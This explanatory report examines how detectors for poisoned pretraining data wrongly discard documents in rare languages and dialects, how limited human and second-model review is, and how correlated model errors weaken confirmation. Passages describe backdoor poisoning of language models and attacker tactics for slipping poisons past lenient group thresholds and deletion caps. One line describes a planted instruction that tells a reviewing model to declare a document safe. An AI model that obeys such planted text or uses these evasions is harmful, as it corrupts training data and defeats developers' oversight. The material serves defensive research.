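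In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed whole documents, starting with the most medical, until they had deleted 20% of the tokens in an educational web corpus. On a test sample, this caught 99% of the medical documents, but 55% of the documents it flagged were not medical. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the filtered text and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary web text, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than without filtering. This small improvement is hard to interpret because the test text included only documents that would have passed the filter. On general exam questions, the change in loss ranged from −0.10 to +0.03.

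Performance on biology fell much more, although the researchers had wanted to preserve it. The loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by between 0.30 and 0.49. With an increase of 0.4, the model gives each token of the correct answer about a third less probability, on average. Rathi and Radford also found a slight decline in biology after token filtering, but none in more distant subjects.

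### Losses that an average hides

Glarou and Jaggi happened to test biology separately. A general benchmark average could easily have hidden the damage. Suppose a filter deleted everything a model needed for one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and the model's score in that subject fell from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing. If all subjects counted equally, the MMLU score would fall by about 0.35 points. O'Brien's general average, which includes MMLU as one of four tests, would fall by less than 0.1 points. Scores often differed by much more than that between O'Brien's models, so nobody would notice the drop.

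These tests leave out many parts of a web corpus. An English benchmark can't detect that a filter has removed most of the text in a small language, and an exam can't detect the loss of a particular dialect or style of writing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions may have had effects that standard benchmarks do not measure.

The average value of a document can therefore be a poor estimate of V for the documents a detector flags. In the running example, a million false positives might be spread evenly, so that every subject loses one document in a thousand. Or they might be all the documents on a subject that makes up a thousandth of the corpus. The corpus shrinks by 0.1% either way, but in the second case the model has no documents left to learn that subject from.

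## Which legitimate documents are wrongly discarded

A detector's overall false-positive rate is an average dominated by the most common kinds of document in the corpus. The detector can therefore discard most of the legitimate documents in a language or dialect that is rare in the corpus without visibly changing the average. It may also be most likely to discard these documents, because many detectors give rare kinds of text higher suspicion scores.

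### How a small group disappears in the average

The group false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents of one kind, such as one language, that the detector flags. The overall rate combines the group rates in proportion to the size of each group:

overall false-positive rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of legitimate documents × group false-positive rate)

Suppose that 2,000 of the billion documents in the running example are in one rare language, and a detector wrongly flags half of them. Those 1,000 false flags add only 1 in a million to the detector's overall false-positive rate. If that rate is 0.1%, it would still round to 0.1% without them.

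A much stricter detector, with the false-positive rate of 9 in 10 million needed for 50% precision, flags only 900 legitimate documents in the whole corpus. That is still enough to remove every document in a language with fewer than 900, and many languages are that small. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 5 billion web documents in languages other than English. The dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, of which 1,394 have 1,000 documents or fewer and 642 have 100 or fewer. Those 1,394 together hold at most about 816,000 documents, or less than 0.02% of the dataset, so a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.02% could delete them all.

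In 70% of the combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Documents from the same site tend to look alike, so a detector may keep or flag most of the documents in such a language at once.

A developer who knows which documents are in a language can count how many of them the detector flags, but that count is a weak guide to how many pages it will flag in the next crawl. If the detector flags none of the 2,000 documents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate for the group, which is 1,500 times one in a million. The random sample of 3 million documents that would test the overall rate contains only about six in this language.

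### Why unusual text gets high scores

Some detectors use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has n tokens and the model gave the ith token a probability pᵢ after reading the ones before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. A model trained mainly on standard English gives lower probabilities to the words of a rare language, the spellings of a dialect or the part numbers in a table, so text containing them has high perplexity whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

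Developers already use perplexity to discard data. *SynthCoder* (2025), which presents a code-completion model, dropped the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest, on the grounds that very high values more often indicate errors. On a web corpus, a similar rule could remove every document in a language that made up less than 5% of the text.

Technical vocabulary also raises perplexity. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a study of poisoned documents in the databases that chatbots search, gives typical values of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation, measured with the small model GPT-2. Thornton kept the perplexity of his poisoned documents below 100. A threshold of 50 might catch many of them, but it would also flag most technical documentation.

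Other detectors turn each document into a point in space and flag points that lie far from the rest. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, simulated two groups of points and made one group progressively smaller. As it shrank, its outlier scores rose, and the detector flagged its members increasingly often relative to the larger group's. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) suggests that, in detectors that compress their data, this happens because the model uses its limited capacity on common features and reproduces rare ones badly. In one set of face images, African Americans were under 15% of the people but made up many of the outliers.

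The same study suggests that a group can stand out not only because of its size but also because its members vary in some irrelevant way, such as the hats they wear, or because someone labelled them wrongly. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) likewise concludes that outlier detection can be biased for reasons other than skewed data.

If a classifier is trained on examples of poisoned and legitimate text, and nearly all the legitimate examples are in standard English, it may also learn to treat other varieties of English as suspicious.

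Even a modest difference in average scores has a large effect at high thresholds. The table compares most documents with a group that scores somewhat higher on average. As before, it assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spreads.

| Rate for most documents | Rate for a group 1 standard deviation higher | Rate for a group 2 standard deviations higher | Documents lost out of 2,000, if 2 higher |
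|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 740 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% | 280 |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 0.29% | 6 |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of legitimate documents discarded in every group, but it widens the relative gap between groups' false-positive rates. In the group that scores two standard deviations higher, the false-positive rate is 37 times the usual rate at the first threshold and about 2,900 times at the last.

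### Evidence from poison detectors

The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds. Most birds appeared against a matching background, and water birds on land were the rarest group. The researchers added poisoned images amounting to 1% of the training set, each with a trigger and a wrong label. They then looked for unusual examples using a common method, training a first model and picking out the images it got wrong.

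This method flagged 98.5% of the poisons and 94.6% of the water birds on land, the rarest group. It also flagged 36.9% of the land birds on water, a second rare group with over three times as many images, but only 5.0% of the common groups. As a poison detector, it would have a likelihood ratio of about 20 against the common groups but only 1.04 against water birds on land, so a flag would barely help distinguish poisons from images in that group.

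The method was meant to find neglected groups so that a second model could give them more weight, but many poisoning defences rely on similar signs. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested such defences, they removed minority images along with the poisons, which reduced accuracy on the worst-served group, in one case from 55% to 41%. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no rule based only on how hard an example is to learn can distinguish poisons from minority examples. The bird experiment may overstate the problem for text, because the attacker gave the poisons the same label as the rarest group, and web pages have no labels that could be wrong.

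A similar effect may explain why TraceGuard, the detector for images with captions, removed far more of one source's examples when it screened a mixture of sources than when it screened that source alone.

Thornton's experiments suggest that specialist vocabulary can hide poisoned documents. He planted documents about attacks, such as ways to bypass a login system, among 96,561 Wikipedia articles and among 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum. One detector scored each document by the average rarity of its words. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.400 on Wikipedia and 0.010 on the forum, a 40-fold difference. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia but common on a security forum. A detector that measured distance from the average document showed a 13-fold difference.

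The size of the gap is doubtful. Thornton also reports that the word-rarity detector caught two thirds of the forum's poisons at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 68 false alerts. Even with only three poisons present, that implies an F1 of about 0.05, five times the reported best. He calls these detection results exploratory, and the comparison used only nine attacks on each collection.

The difference also depends on where the detector learns which words are rare. In a web corpus of a billion documents, a forum of this size would make up about 0.007% of the text, so its everyday vocabulary would count as rare. The detector could then flag much of the forum. This would produce about 68,000 false flags, or about 7% of all false flags if the overall false-positive rate were 0.1%.

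### Rare languages

To measure a group's false-positive rate, a developer first has to find the group's documents. For languages, this means running language-identification software, which has the same base-rate problem as a poison detector. When a language is rare, even a low error rate can mean that most documents labeled as that language are in other languages.

Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* Suppose 40% of texts are in English and one in a million is in a rare language. If a text fits the rare language 100 times better than it fits English, the odds are still 4,000 to 1 that it is English, and a program that uses these odds will label it English. Such a program can miss every text in the rare language with almost no effect on its overall accuracy. Training on more examples of the rare language makes the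 program find it more often, but also makes it mistake more text in other languages for the rare one.

When Caswell and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020, they found a different kind of junk under each language label. Text labelled Aymara or Turkmen mostly came from old fonts that modern software misreads. The Ilocano label was applied to garbled JavaScript, and the Dimli label to broken web page code. Most of the supposed Chechen was Russian with a space between every letter, and most of the Uyghur was Kazakh or Kyrgyz in Arabic script, which the program had never learned to recognise. Even Cherokee, which has a unique alphabet, was affected, because people decorate English words with Cherokee characters that look like Latin letters.

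Filtering these collections sometimes discarded genuine text. One filter kept a sentence only if at least 20% of its words appeared in a word list for the language. For Oromo, this raised the share of sentences in the right language from 5% to 78% and kept 98% of genuine sentences in a separate test set. For Chuvash, a language of Russia with many Russian loanwords, the filter kept only 43% of genuine sentences, and the share in the right language fell from 5% to 3%. Caswell and colleagues found that the best method varied widely between languages.

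The problem remains in newer datasets. Penedo and colleagues used software that distinguishes 1,880 languages, then applied their own word lists to the rarer ones. For about a third of roughly 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained no distinctive word of the language. The researchers also asked native speakers to read 2,000 random documents for each of three languages.

| Language | In the right language before filtering | In the right language after filtering | Genuine documents kept |
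|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The last column is equivalent to one minus a group's false-positive rate. An audit can establish little about this rate for a rare language. Only about 35 of the 2,000 documents labelled Moroccan Arabic were genuine, and the filter discarded four of them, so the true rate of loss could be from 3% to 27%. To show that a detector's false-positive rate for Moroccan Arabic was below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 genuine documents, none of them flagged. If only 1.8% of labelled documents are genuine, as in this sample, speakers would have to read roughly 170,000 to find that many.

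Language-identification software has no label for some languages. Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers and an active online revival, but Dent and colleagues report that none of the leading systems includes it. When they tested Google Translate on a sentence in Louisiana Creole, it identified the language as Bambara, a language spoken in Mali. A developer who relies on such software can't calculate a false-positive rate for Louisiana Creole, however many documents in that language the detector deletes.

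Dent and colleagues recommend using context, such as a page's web address or the community that produced it. Penedo and colleagues used web addresses for languages such as Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its words with English. Their word list was so short that filtering with it discarded genuine pages, so they restored any page whose address contained a term such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng".

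All these figures concern language identification, and there appear to be no comparable figures by language for poison detectors.

### Dialects, regions and kinds of writing

Most of the evidence on dialects comes from filters for quality, toxicity and language, which do not look for poison, though some use the same kinds of score as filters that do. The clearest case is African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Deas and colleagues searched 12 mostly English corpora for it. The proportion of documents ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%, except in a corpus of educational pages, where it was lower. At 0.007%, the running example would contain 70,000 such documents.

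The study includes two versions of the C4 corpus, one with and one without a block list of offensive words, so the list's removal rate for a group of documents can be measured. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%. Among documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language, it removed 166,000 of 447,000, or 37%. Some of those removals were intended, since native speakers judged fewer of the remaining texts inappropriate or stereotyped. But the list also changed which grammatical features remained, and sentences that leave out a form of "to be", such as "he running", became much rarer.

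Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average, which makes those documents more likely to be removed. The number of documents a developer would lose depends on the score threshold for removal, so it can't be calculated from the averages alone.

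The labels are also unreliable. The test used documents that the classifier considered at least 80% likely to be African American Language. Native speakers checked C4 texts with similarly high probabilities and found features of the language in fewer than a third. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Part of the filters' apparent bias against the dialect may therefore come from reasonably rejecting keyword spam, though the native speakers checked a different corpus from the one used in the test.

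Place and subject matter also affect which legitimate documents are discarded. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had written them, then applied ten quality and language filters to other pages from the same sites. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a site from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed a test for English. Some of the removed pages contained names of local people and products that the software did not recognise as English, and others mixed English with another language.

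One of the filters measured perplexity using a model trained on Wikipedia. When set to remove 10% of all pages, it removed 24% of pages from fashion sites and 23% of pages from online shops. Lucy and colleagues looked at pages from these sites that had scored poorly on language filters and found many lists of product names and specifications. The perplexity filter's ranking of topics had a correlation of 0.86 with a language filter's ranking, but only 0.38 with that of a quality classifier also trained on Wikipedia. A perplexity threshold may therefore mainly measure how closely a page resembles ordinary English prose.

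One set of rules removed a larger share of organisations' pages (28.3%) than of individuals' (25.9%), although Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. With wealth, education and school size held constant, schools in entirely rural counties scored about 7 percentage points lower than those in entirely urban ones. These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Scores also varied by genre, with Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scoring lower than amateur fan fiction.

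The same study included 12,100 English essays by non-native speakers taking a language exam. The essay question affected the filter's score far more than the examiner's grade did. The study had no essays by native speakers for comparison, so the results do not show whether the filter penalised non-native English.

The evidence on code and badly formatted text is also indirect, because none of it measures a poison detector's false-positive rate. The pipeline in the Poison Fountain tests rejected some real code, but it was screening for low quality rather than poison. The shop pages show that lists of specifications can fail language and perplexity filters, and the garbled PDFs that Caswell and colleagues found show that damaged text can collect at one end of a score. A detector designed to find gibberish might well flag garbled PDFs, while one designed to find malicious instructions might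 pass them and flag programming tutorials.

### Separate thresholds for each group

One remedy is to compare each document with others of its kind, as Penedo and colleagues did for language and quality filters in *FineWeb2*. An earlier multilingual dataset had kept documents only if the identification software was at least 70% confident of the language. When they tested this threshold, it removed 3% of the text labelled Arabic but at least 70% of that labelled Swahili. They instead set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median confidence, but always between 30% and 90%.

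For some quality rules, they set each language's threshold to remove the same share of text as the English threshold removed from English. For others, they set it to remove the most extreme 10% of a reference text, such as the language's Wikipedia. Models trained on the finished dataset outperformed those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, though the researchers had also made other changes.

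Equal removal rates are not always the right goal. In the threshold tests, the best Swahili model came from discarding 70% of the text labelled Swahili, while the best Arabic model came from discarding about 5%. The text labelled Swahili probably included much more text in other languages than the text labelled Arabic did. Shekhar and colleagues designed a detector to flag equal shares of each group. They point out that flagging documents at random could also meet this goal, so they also required the detector to keep the original ranking of suspicion within each group.

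Separate poison-screening thresholds are hard to set for small groups. With 2,000 legitimate documents for calibration, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1 in 2,001, about 500 times the one-in-a-million rate. A threshold at that level would wrongly flag about one of the language's documents, a tolerable loss. But if each of the 1,868 language-script combinations in *FineWeb2* lost one document, there would be about twice as many false flags as the 900 that 50% precision allows in the running example. A developer could pool related languages to get stricter thresholds, but the screen might then treat the smallest language in the pool as an outlier again.

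*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes a more cautious method for ordinary classifiers. It finds abnormal examples within each subgroup, removes a suspicious set from one subgroup at a time, retrains the model and checks its performance on clean data. This shows which subgroup contains the most poisoned examples and limits the loss of clean ones. Retraining a large language model for every suspicious set would take far too much compute, but a developer might test the method on small models.

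Native speakers can check whether flagged documents are genuine, but finding these speakers takes effort. Penedo and colleagues arranged audits for only three languages. How well speakers agree also depends on the question. Three native speakers of African American Language agreed fairly well on whether a text contained its features, but hardly at all on whether a language model should produce such text.

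### What leniency offers an attacker

Raising the threshold for a group can let more poisons through. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.99 catches 58% of poisons. If legitimate documents in one group score two standard deviations higher than usual, the developer must raise that group's threshold by the same amount to keep its false-positive rate at 0.1%. The detector then catches only 3.6% of poisons disguised as members of the group, if they score no higher than other poisons. An attacker who wants 250 poisons to survive would need to plant about 260 instead of 590.

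Those 260 poisons would be easy to notice in a very small group. Among 2,000 legitimate documents in a rare language, they would make up about one document in nine, and a speaker who read 30 documents at random would almost certainly come across one. They would be harder to notice among 50 million pages of code, where they would make up fewer than one document in 190,000.

An attacker may not need to write in the group's language. Repeating "essay" was enough to get English text labelled as Oromo, and anyone can put "pidgin" in a web address. If only 2% of the documents labelled Gilaki are in Gilaki, a lenient threshold for that label mostly applies to text that isn't in Gilaki.

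Giving small groups more weight after screening carries a similar risk. In the image experiments, methods that amplified neglected groups also amplified the poisons, and raised one attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues combined such a method with a poisoning defence, but a strict defence removed too many minority images for the amplification to help, and a lenient one left enough poisons for the attack to work.

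A developer could instead cap the share of each group that the detector may delete. With a cap of 1%, the language with 2,000 documents would lose at most 20. But if an attacker added 1,000 poisoned documents labelled as that language, the cap would allow only 30 deletions and leave at least 970 of them in the corpus. The attacker could also plant a few crude decoys with very high scores to use up the permitted deletions. It is safer to use the cap as an alarm. When flags in a group exceed it, the developer can hold back the flagged documents until someone who knows the language has read a sample.

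## Sending flagged documents to review instead of deleting them

A developer can send flagged documents to a reviewer, either a person or a second program, and delete only those that the reviewer confirms as poisons. A false flag then takes up reviewing time instead of removing a legitimate document. But review does not reduce the number of flags, and it can't find poisons that the detector never flagged. In the running example, a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% still flags a million legitimate documents and misses 100 poisons, which go into training without review.

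Review can also let poisons back in:

overall recall = detector's recall × share of flagged poisons that the reviewer recognises

If a reviewer recognises 70% of the flagged poisons, overall recall falls from 90% to 63%. The model then trains on 370 poisons, compared with 100 if every flagged document were deleted. In Souly's experiments, 250 poisons were enough to implant the gibberish backdoor.

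### How many flags people can read

At one minute per document, reading all the flagged documents in the example takes about 16,700 hours, or nine years of full-time work for one person. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags ten times as many documents, which take about 167,000 hours to read.

One minute may be too short to review a document. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), people took 16 to 21 seconds on average to judge a simulated security alarm, but each alarm was a short table of facts about two logins. Documents in the *Olmo 3* mix average about 1,530 tokens, or more than 1,000 English words, which take four or five minutes to read. A reviewer who skims for a minute could easily miss a planted comment at the bottom of a page.

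A fixed review budget limits the false-positive rate a developer can accept. As before, N is the number of documents, p the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate.

1. Reviewers with B hours who spend t minutes on each document can read C = 60B/t documents.
2. The detector flags N × p × r poisons and N × (1 − p) × f legitimate documents.
3. The reviewers can read every flag only if these two numbers add up to C or less.
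4. Solving for f gives the limit:

f ≤ (C − N × p × r) / (N × (1 − p))

The table applies this to the running example, with a review time of one minute per document. The last column shows results for the earlier detector, which has normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.99, with the threshold set to flag exactly as many documents as the reviewers can read.

| Reviewing time | Documents read | Highest false-positive rate at 90% recall | Poisons flagged by the AUROC 0.99 detector |
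|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 hours | 6,000 | 5 in a million | 140 |
| 1,000 hours | 60,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 290 |
| 10,000 hours | 600,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 520 |
| 100,000 hours | 6 million | 0.6% | 780 |

Each extra hour of review brings a smaller gain. Going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 lets reviewers see another 230 poisoned documents, or about one for every 39 extra hours. Flagging 900 poisoned documents with this detector would require about 370,000 hours of review.

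Review is also worthwhile only if the documents it saves are worth more than the reviewers' time. If reviewers earn $20 an hour and spend a minute on each document, reviewing the million flagged documents costs about $330,000. This saves about 0.1% of the corpus, so the whole corpus must be worth more than about $330 million, unless the flagged documents are worth more than average.

### Why people miss rare poisons

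Only 0.09% of the flagged documents in the example are poisoned, or about one in 1,100. A reviewer who read 480 flagged documents a day would see a poisoned one every two or three days.

People tend to miss things they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured it in 2005 with a visual search task. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A common explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

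In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search simulated X-rays of luggage for banned items, some of which are about as rare as the poisons in the running example. Mitroff and Biggs (2013) analysed millions of the game's trials in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of trials but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. If reviewers also recognised only 27% of the poisons they saw, they would catch 243 of the 900 flagged, and 757 poisons in all would reach the model.

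Training does not stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare, though paid reviewers might still do better than people playing a game. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. The effect may be weaker when targets are obvious. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Reviewers might therefore notice most gibberish poisons but miss subtler ones.

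Most remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of common targets and telling people whether they had found them, but this also increased false alarms. Studies disagree on whether a second reader helps, and adding one would double the hours spent reviewing documents for poison.

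In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues developed the idea of inserting known targets. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a known T among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones. False alarms stayed rare. When students had to look for two different letters, they improved more at finding the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays.

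A developer could likewise add test poisons to the review queue. Raising the share of poisons from 0.09% to 1% would take about 9,200 test poisons and add less than 1% to the reviewing time. The letter experiment suggests this would mainly help reviewers find poisons that resemble the test ones, but a developer may not know what the real ones look like. The benefit may also be smaller in real screening work, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

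Making reviewers more suspicious may be easier. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some people that they were missing about 40% of cancers in a set of mammograms, when most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, but became no better at distinguishing mammograms that showed cancer from those that didn't. The extra false alarms would be harmful in medicine, but in poison review, someone who wrongly condemned 5% of the legitimate flagged documents would delete 50,000 of them, compared with a million if the developer deleted every flagged document.

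### Evidence from security alarms

Computer security analysts do similar work, sorting through alarms that are mostly false. In a controlled experiment, one group reviewed 25 real and 25 false alarms, and another reviewed 7 real and 43 false. The typical participant caught about 85% of the real alarms in both groups. But the group with 86% false alarms had a median precision of 33%, compared with 80% for the other group, and took about 40% longer.

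Much of that fall in precision comes from the base rate. The average scores imply that people wrongly escalated 28% of false alarms when half the alarms were false and 23% when 86% were. They therefore judged false alarms no worse when more alarms were false, but they had many more of them to judge and fewer real alarms. The experiment lasted less than an hour, and one alarm in seven was real even in the harder condition, so the results may not apply to months of review in which only one document in 1,100 is poisoned. An earlier email experiment, which the same study cites, found that people detected fewer attacks when only 1% of messages were malicious.

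*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on alert fatigue. At one large organisation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Overloaded analysts cope by silencing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity or relying too heavily on the tool's own severity score. If people reviewing documents for poison silenced a category, attackers could exploit it just as they could exploit a lenient threshold for one group of documents. The evidence that analysts' decisions get worse over time is weaker, because it comes mainly from analysts' own accounts of their work.

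In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 of 20 security workers agreed that their tools often produced false positives. Interviews with 21 workers suggested that many of these alarms had correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation. A poison detector could raise the same kind of false alarm by flagging a long random string on a page that has a good reason to contain one.

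The same paper recounts the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A new $1.6 million detection tool identified the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Many security teams avoid automatic action because a mistake could disrupt the business. People building a training corpus have less reason to avoid it, because mistakenly deleting an ordinary web page doesn't disrupt anything.

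### Whether a reader can recognise a poison

Even an attentive reviewer may not recognize a poisoned document. A reader would probably notice several hundred random tokens at the end of a document but could mistake them for a damaged PDF. A comment expressing a preference for Boeing over Airbus looks like an ordinary opinion. The poisoned answers that Draganov and colleagues created, such as a temperature converted to Fahrenheit, contain nothing a reader would object to. In each case, the reviewer sees one document and does not know whether hundreds of others share its odd phrase or opinion.

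A reviewer's explanation may not help anyone check the decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees made the right decision 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification.

Documents in rare languages are also harder to review, because the developer may have nobody who can read them. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial substitute for such readers. It presents a family of small models that label documents in 57 languages and describe each one in an English sentence, so that English speakers can inspect text they can't read. But *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 language-script combinations, and a one-sentence description would probably leave out a trigger. The developer must still either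 delete the documents nobody can read, which leaves rare languages without the protection of review, or keep them and let attackers hide poisons there.

### Asking a second model to confirm the flags

A second model can read a million flagged documents much faster than people can. Suppose that it also has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and that its mistakes are independent of the detector's:

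1. The detector flags 900 poisons and about 1 million legitimate documents.
2. The second model confirms 90% of the 900 poisons, which is 810.
3. It confirms 0.1% of the million legitimate documents, which is about 1,000.
4. Precision is 810/1,810, or about 45%.

The detector alone has a precision of 0.09%. Adding a second model that provides independent evidence raises precision sharply because the likelihood ratios multiply. Each model has a ratio of 900, so together they have a ratio of 810,000, close to the million needed for even odds in this example. People could read the remaining 1,810 documents in about 30 hours, and poisons would no longer be rare among them. However, recall would be lower, and 190 poisons would now reach the model being trained.

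If the second model wrongly confirms 5% of the detector's false flags instead of 0.1%, 50,000 legitimate documents remain flagged and precision falls to 1.6%. This can happen even if the second model's false-positive rate over the whole corpus is 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag a million documents, including 50,000 that the detector also wrongly flagged.

The correlation between the two models' mistakes can be very small and still have this effect. On the usual scale, 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the models make exactly the same mistakes. If both have a false-positive rate of f and the correlation is c, then

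share of false flags confirmed = f + c × (1 − f)

| Correlation between mistakes | Share of false flags confirmed | Legitimate documents confirmed | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 0.009 | 1% | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.049 | 5% | 50,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 500,000 | 0.16% |

A correlation of 0.05 removes nearly all the benefit of independence here, although it would count as negligible in most research. To detect it, the developer has to run the second model on documents that the detector has already flagged, because testing each model separately on random documents would not reveal it. A random sample of a million documents yields about 1,000 flags, nearly all of them false. If the second model confirms about 50 of these, the confirmation rate is about 5%, and nobody has to read the other 950 to measure it.

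Correlation between the two models' successes helps. If the same poisons are easy for both to detect, the second model will confirm more than 90% of those the detector flagged. At best it confirms all 900, and only 100 poisons reach the model being trained.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Two detectors are likely to make some of the same mistakes because some legitimate documents, such as garbled PDFs and pages about hacking, get high poison scores from almost any detector. The detectors may also have been trained on similar web text or the same examples of poison.

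Tests on question answering suggest that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as their capabilities increased, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. A stronger second model may therefore be more accurate but less independent of the first.

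Using many models to review flagged documents does not necessarily prevent errors, because the models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

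Looking inside the models may not help either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true, so two models that each accepted both claims must have made the same mistake. The study also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated across models as the errors in the answers, and harder to detect.

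None of these experiments tested poison detectors, so they don't show whether a second model would wrongly confirm 1%, 5% or 50% of false flags. They do suggest that 0.1% is unlikely for two similar language models. A check that uses different information, such as a page's history, might be less correlated with the detector.

An attacker could also target the reviewing model by including an instruction in a poisoned document that tells any model reading it to declare the document safe. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing security tools built on language models against this kind of attack.

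### Anthropic's two-step filter

Anthropic tried a two-step filter on pretraining data to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not poisoned documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to score documents, including matching them against a list of dangerous terms, running simple word-based classifiers, and checking whether a model trained on harmful text predicted them unusually well.

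The two best methods used language models as classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Both scores come from synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version of it without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions about dangerous topics.

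Such scores are a poor guide to performance at low prevalence. If half the documents in the test set were harmful, and false positives and false negatives were equally common, an F1 of 0.96 would mean a false-positive rate of about 4%, or 40 million false flags in the running example.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned it with the small model. They then tested two additions. One had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the small model's results, and the other also flagged documents that contained many of the listed dangerous terms. They trained new models on the filtered data, replacing deleted documents so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples.

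Adding the more accurate classifier as a second step left models with slightly more of the unwanted knowledge than using the small model alone, for the same effect on ordinary science. The researchers suggest one reason may be that real web pages differed from the synthetic test documents. They also think harm may be hard to define in written instructions, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Adding the list of terms brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents it would flag.

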